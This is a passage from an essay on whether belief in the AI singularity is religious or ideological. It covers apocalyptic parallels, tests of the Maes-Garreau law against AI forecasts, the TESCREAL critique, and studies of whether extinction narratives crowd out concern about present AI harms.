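Bostrom's models use the same formula for a life of 1,400 years and an ordinary death rate. Some critics would object before considering the calculation, because they think the promise of such a life belongs to religion. People who call the singularity a faith may mean that it repeats religious end-time stories, that believers choose its date so that they will be saved, or that it is the creed of a political movement. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

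### The likeness to end-time stories

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the best-known comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt out of place in a corrupt world. They expected a perfect world to replace it and the faithful to receive new bodies fit to live there. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and other writers on robots. These writers object to bodies that forget, tire and die, look forward to a world of machine intelligence, and expect uploading to supply the new body. However, the ancient writers often wrote under foreign rule and trusted God to rescue them, while the modern writers complain mainly about biology and trust evolution or Moore's law.

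Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, places the singularity in a long history of prophecies of a golden age. Hughes, the sociologist who advised transhumanists to drop their libertarian image, was running a transhumanist institute when he wrote the article. Such prophecies, he points out, usually promise longer lives as well as a better society. In one Buddhist text, people under the coming Buddha live to 80,000. In Francis Bacon's 1626 novel *New Atlantis*, scientists pursue both goals, and their work includes "the prolongation of life" and "the restitution of youth."

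In the 1830s the preacher John Darby taught that God would "rapture" believers, carrying them off into immortal bodies. Hughes sees a similar division between saved and unsaved in the beliefs of people who expect the singularity soon. Most of them, he writes, have a "Left Behind" expectation that they and other well-connected technical people will merge with superintelligence. His clearest example is Moravec, who wrote that anyone who fails to keep up with more advanced neighbors is "likely to be eaten," and that this might be the usual fate of humans who stay too long on Earth.

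Kurzweil has joked about the resemblance to religion by printing a picture of himself as a street prophet, but Hughes reports that most believers reject the comparison angrily. He quotes a list of differences that a believer presumably added to Wikipedia. According to the list, people would cause the singularity, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what they do, insiders get no privileges, nobody takes revenge on unbelievers, and the belief rests on evidence.

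Some of these differences are real, but they don't all apply to every writer. Good's argument depends on people keeping control of the machine, so its outcome is uncertain and human action matters. Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can, and Kurzweil's claim that a law sets the pace, leave people much less to decide. Moravec's future has insiders, as does any future in which only the rich reach longevity escape velocity in time. The resemblance to religion is therefore much closer for Kurzweil and Moravec than for Good.

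In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), who has studied people trying to defeat death by technical means, calls the movement a secular scientific project. Its founders were mostly atheists, and cryonics treats death as a technical problem. But Farman finds a religious element in many transhumanists' belief that history has a fixed destination, an idea secular humanists had rejected. The biologist Julian Huxley opened his 1957 essay *Transhumanism* with the claim that "the universe is becoming conscious of itself," and gave humanity the job of helping that process along. In later versions, machines take over the job and humans become obsolete. Robert Ettinger, who launched cryonics, applied the label of religion to other movements, calling communism and Western humanism the "principal secular religions."

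Farman's point matters because claiming a cosmic purpose is different from making a forecast. People will be able to check by the end of 2029 whether a machine can do everything a human can, but no observation could show that this was the purpose of the universe. Someone can accept the forecast without believing in the purpose, as most researchers who now expect AGI soon probably do.

A forecast isn't false just because it resembles a religious story. Hughes notes that the threat of nuclear war energized both religious and secular prophets of doom after 1945. Their prophecies resembled older ones, but the nuclear weapons they feared existed. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, quotes critics who said that claims about AI and extinction "sound closer to a religion than research." The remark is about how the claims sound and doesn't address whether a machine could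 escape control.

The likeness does give readers a reason for care, because a story with a familiar and satisfying plot can spread further than its evidence deserves. Its popularity is therefore weak support for it. The likeness also suggests looking at what believers do when a predicted date passes. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return by October 1844. When nothing happened, some of his followers decided that the date was right and that the event had taken place in heaven. Yudkowsky, by contrast, gave up his central assumption about superintelligence and called his earlier plans a mistake. Kurzweil has done neither, but moves some of his dates and rates the rest of his predictions highly.

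### Dates that save the forecaster

The charge about motive is easier to test because it leads to a prediction. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, proposed what he called the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that most of the favorable predictions about future technology are set at the latest date the predictor could live to see. The suggested reason is that people want to believe they will escape death.

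Kelly got the idea from a story about Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT. In the story, she collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds, and every predicted date matched the year the predictor would turn 70. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* explains that Kelly heard this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks and that nobody kept the data.

Better data exist for predictions of human-level AI. The Singularity Institute paid two researchers to collect published predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found 95 that gave some kind of date. If everyone lived to 80 and followed the law exactly, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so age and predicted wait would have a correlation of −1. Three analyses have looked for this pattern, using different selections of the data.

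| Analysis | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala's first count, assuming death at 80 | 65 with usable ages | 31 put AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 after it |
| Armstrong and Sotala's paper | 55 | 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death |
| AI Impacts' edited dataset | 65 in all | correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait |

None of these results fits the law. Twelve of 55 is 22 percent, and about 17 percent would fall that close by chance if predictions were spread evenly over the sixty years around each person's expected death. The correlation is close to zero. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that the editors removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, so a few frequent forecasters do not dominate the result.

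The sample is small, however. Even if all 65 predictions had usable ages, the data would be compatible with any true correlation between roughly −0.26 and 0.23, so a weak version of the law could still hold. The test also concerns human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone from death. AI Impacts suggests that the law may still apply to uploading and the singularity, which might prevent death and were the subject of Maes's lost data.

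A wish can bias everyone's forecast without making forecasts correlate with age. Suppose an unbiased forecast would put AI forty years away, and everyone who wants AI halves that number. A 25-year-old and a 65-year-old who both want AI will then say twenty years, and a test for correlation with age will find none. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that people predict AI will arrive in their own last years, but much weaker evidence against wishful thinking in general. AI Impacts proposes a better test for wishful thinking, which is to check whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

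A result about a group also can't rule out that fear of missing the rescue shapes one member's prediction. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, will turn 81 in 2029, the year for which he predicts human-level AI. That fits the law almost perfectly. He has repeatedly moved his date for longevity escape velocity, which has always been a few years away. But he would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity itself, and may not live to see it. The motive also doesn't explain why people who dread AI, such as Christiano, expect it soon. They may have other motives, since it can be flattering to be the one who sees a disaster coming.

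Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, in which 34 of the 95 predictions they analysed put AI between 16 and 25 years away. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions, but this conclusion rested on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. The error does not affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law. When Armstrong sorted the predictors again, 54 percent of the people working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away,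 compared with 27 percent of other AI researchers. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so this gap could come from who enters the field rather than from wishful thinking.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. A person may believe in an afterlife out of fear, and there may still be one. But ignoring origins altogether would be foolish, because a person's belief is often the only evidence others have.

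Suppose a reader gives human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and then hears a forecaster predict that it will. If the forecaster would predict this 90 percent of the time when AI was going to arrive by then and 30 percent of the time when it wasn't, the reader should raise the chance to 75 percent. If the forecaster wants AI so badly that the 30 percent becomes 80, the chance rises only to 53 percent. If the forecaster would make the same prediction either way, it stays at 50. Proof of wishful thinking can therefore make a forecast worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the event less likely than the reader thought before hearing the forecast.

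Whether belief in the singularity is religious or ideological matters more when a claim rests on the judgment of the person making it. According to Armstrong and Sotala, experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast the arrival of AGI have almost none of these advantages. If they give a date without explaining it, readers have only their judgment to rely on, so it is fair to examine their motives. Chalmers, by contrast, stated the premises of his argument for an intelligence explosion, so critics can examine them directly. Even a critic who proved that he wanted to live forever would still have to show that a premise was false.

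### The TESCREAL argument

The third charge concerns a movement more than any one forecaster. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a former transhumanist who now criticizes the movement, argued that so many companies want to build AGI because of a group of views they call TESCREAL. The name comes from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarianism is the belief that the singularity is coming and that people should work toward a good one. Modern cosmists look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

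*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, states the thesis that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI grew out of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes Gebru and Torres's argument for this thesis. From the nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to control who had children. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic technology seemed able to improve people within one generation. Gebru and Torres place the seven TESCREAL views in this second wave because early transhumanists were eugenicists, the communities share many members, and they see in them the same contempt for some groups and the same preoccupation with IQ. They add that the views all promise utopia or threaten apocalypse, and that billionaires have given them tens of billions of dollars.

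Gebru and Torres argue that this ideology is already doing harm. A system meant to do everything has no defined use, so engineers cannot design tests to show what it is safe for. Training such systems takes enormous resources, and poor and marginalized people suffer much of the resulting harm. Companies that warn of extinction can present themselves as protectors of humanity while avoiding responsibility for the products they already sell.

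Their history is partly right. Bell and Taillandier show that Huxley rejected Nazi race science but still ranked peoples as more or less advanced, and wanted eugenic policies alongside population control. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, whom transhumanists also claim as a forerunner, is harder to judge. Hughes is too kind to him in writing that he rejected the pseudo-science and authoritarianism of eugenics. Bell and Taillandier agree that Haldane attacked mainstream eugenicists for treating class and race inequality as natural, but they also quote him on preventing the birth of an "inevitably inefficient one per cent."

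There is also some continuity with earlier practices. Hughes says that transhumanists now regard breeding for better traits as a foolish distraction, but Shulman and Bostrom calculated how many IQ points children could gain if their parents chose among embryos. The main difference is that parents rather than governments would choose.

The views' origins still do not determine whether they are true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the idea of correlation, and his fellow eugenicist Karl Pearson developed the formula for it. AI Impacts used a correlation to test the Maes-Garreau law, and those origins do not make the test less valid. The history of eugenics is a good reason to check whether old prejudices survive in present work, for instance in how people measure intelligence or decide which traits count as improvements. But the argument that nobody can test a system with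 no defined use is equally strong or weak whether or not any transhumanist has read Galton.

### One bundle or several?

Brennan objects in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the label groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people will die if it is delayed. Torres treats both as members of the TESCREAL bundle. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

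But Brennan also thinks the label can be useful. Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other only because they agree that machines can have minds like ours, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence descended from humans should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly share beliefs about voting and free speech that a medieval peasant would notice. Torres's series in Truthdig, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, also traces AI's boosters and doomers to common origins, and the history of the Singularity Institute and its early supporters fits this account well. But critics go wrong when they infer shared aims from shared assumptions, because an argument against Andreessen's wish to build AI quickly doesn't count against Yudkowsky's proposed ban. Brennan points out that Torres, too, supports a moratorium on AI research.

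Brennan argues that the real dispute is factual and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it." Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within thirty years will worry about that, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This is mostly right about the danger itself, since the death of eight billion living people is terrible on any view. But the claim is too strong, because philosophy can affect what people should do about the danger. In Bostrom's model, the recommended delay can be much longer under the same forecasts if future people count.

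Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, reach a similar conclusion about the dispute between "AI ethics," which studies bias, exploitation and other present harms, and "AI safety," which studies loss of control. They describe the two camps as caricatures, but find that a root difference is how likely each side thinks uncontrollable AI is. The sides also differ in values, since one tends to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while the other gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Both support strong regulation and distrust the companies, and they often back the same policies.

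### Do future risks crowd out present ones?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Some experts interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues. Researchers can test this part of the TESCREAL argument by showing people such stories and asking what else worries them.

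Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

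As intended, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support, since these readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. The drop did not appear again in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 people. People thought present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

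*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that Hoes announced the result by contrasting present threats with "sci-fi doom." The essay reasonably takes this as a sign that any bias Hoes had ran against the finding. Hoes and Gilardi draw a modest lesson from their results. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Gilardi says that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

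These experiments are good evidence against the simple claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget about everything else. However, they measured opinions right after people had read a few headlines, and the critics' main complaint is about institutions. Bristow and colleagues report the fear that a focus on existential risk draws money, researchers and government attention away from other problems. Even if people can worry about several problems at once, a foundation has to divide its money among them. Bell and Taillandier cite more than $300 million of investment in AI safety by 2023, but nobody knows how much of it would otherwise have gone to work on bias or labor conditions, since some donors would have given to unrelated causes such as malaria nets. Records of grants, hearings and regulators' staff time from before and after 2023 would be better evidence than another survey.

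Stories of extinction may also do little to mobilize the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilized them least in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children mobilized them most. Campaigners who fear extinction therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well, which makes competition between the two causes less likely, at least in public.

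### Who rules the future, and who is missing

Bell and Taillandier take transhumanism seriously as political thought. Its early British advocates were socialists and its later American ones mostly liberals or libertarians, so they reject the idea that it is a uniform ideology. But they find that nearly all transhumanists think changing human biology will do more good than designing better institutions, and that a scientific or economic elite should lead. Most also want loyalty to humanity or its successors to replace loyalty to nations.

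In 1929, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to guide humanity. His enhanced people would move into space, and Earth might become a zoo, managed so well that its ordinary humans would not know they were there for observation. Huxley, as the first head of UNESCO, hoped that education and mass media would produce a "single world culture." In the 1970s the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, wanted computer networks to let everyone vote directly and make governments unnecessary. He also thought it "primitive" to leave decisions about having children to individuals, and proposed that a center under the United Nations select for quality.

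Bostrom's version is a *singleton*, a single decision-making entity at the highest level in the world, which might be a superintelligent machine. He suggests that posthumans more competent than people today could design it to serve everyone who had a say in its construction. The outcome would depend heavily on who has that say. Bell and Taillandier describe the result as rule by an enlightened, benevolent and eventually nonhuman elite. Their criticism does not depend on whether superintelligence is possible, but if it is, the question of who sets its aims becomes more urgent.

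The people describing these futures have been a narrow group. Hughes describes the movement's base as affluent, educated, male and American, and according to Bristow and colleagues, critics of AI safety say much the same about that field. Such a group can more easily overlook harms to other people and mistake its own wishes for the interests of humanity, though this doesn't make its forecasts wrong. Farman notes that earlier humanists also claimed to speak for everyone, while Europeans used the humanist idea of the human to exclude women, people of African descent and Indigenous peoples from political rights.

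Esfandiary, who was born to an Iranian family, turned this criticism around by accusing Western intellectuals who distrusted technology of wanting the East to stay "cross-legged and contemplative" while they built better lives for themselves. Others have also tried to include themselves in visions of the posthuman future. Farman mentions Martine Rothblatt's transgender transhumanism, a proposed Black transhuman liberation theology and some early anarchist versions. These visions differ greatly from Kurzweil's and from one another, but Farman finds that Silicon Valley's money and power have made the free-market version dominant.
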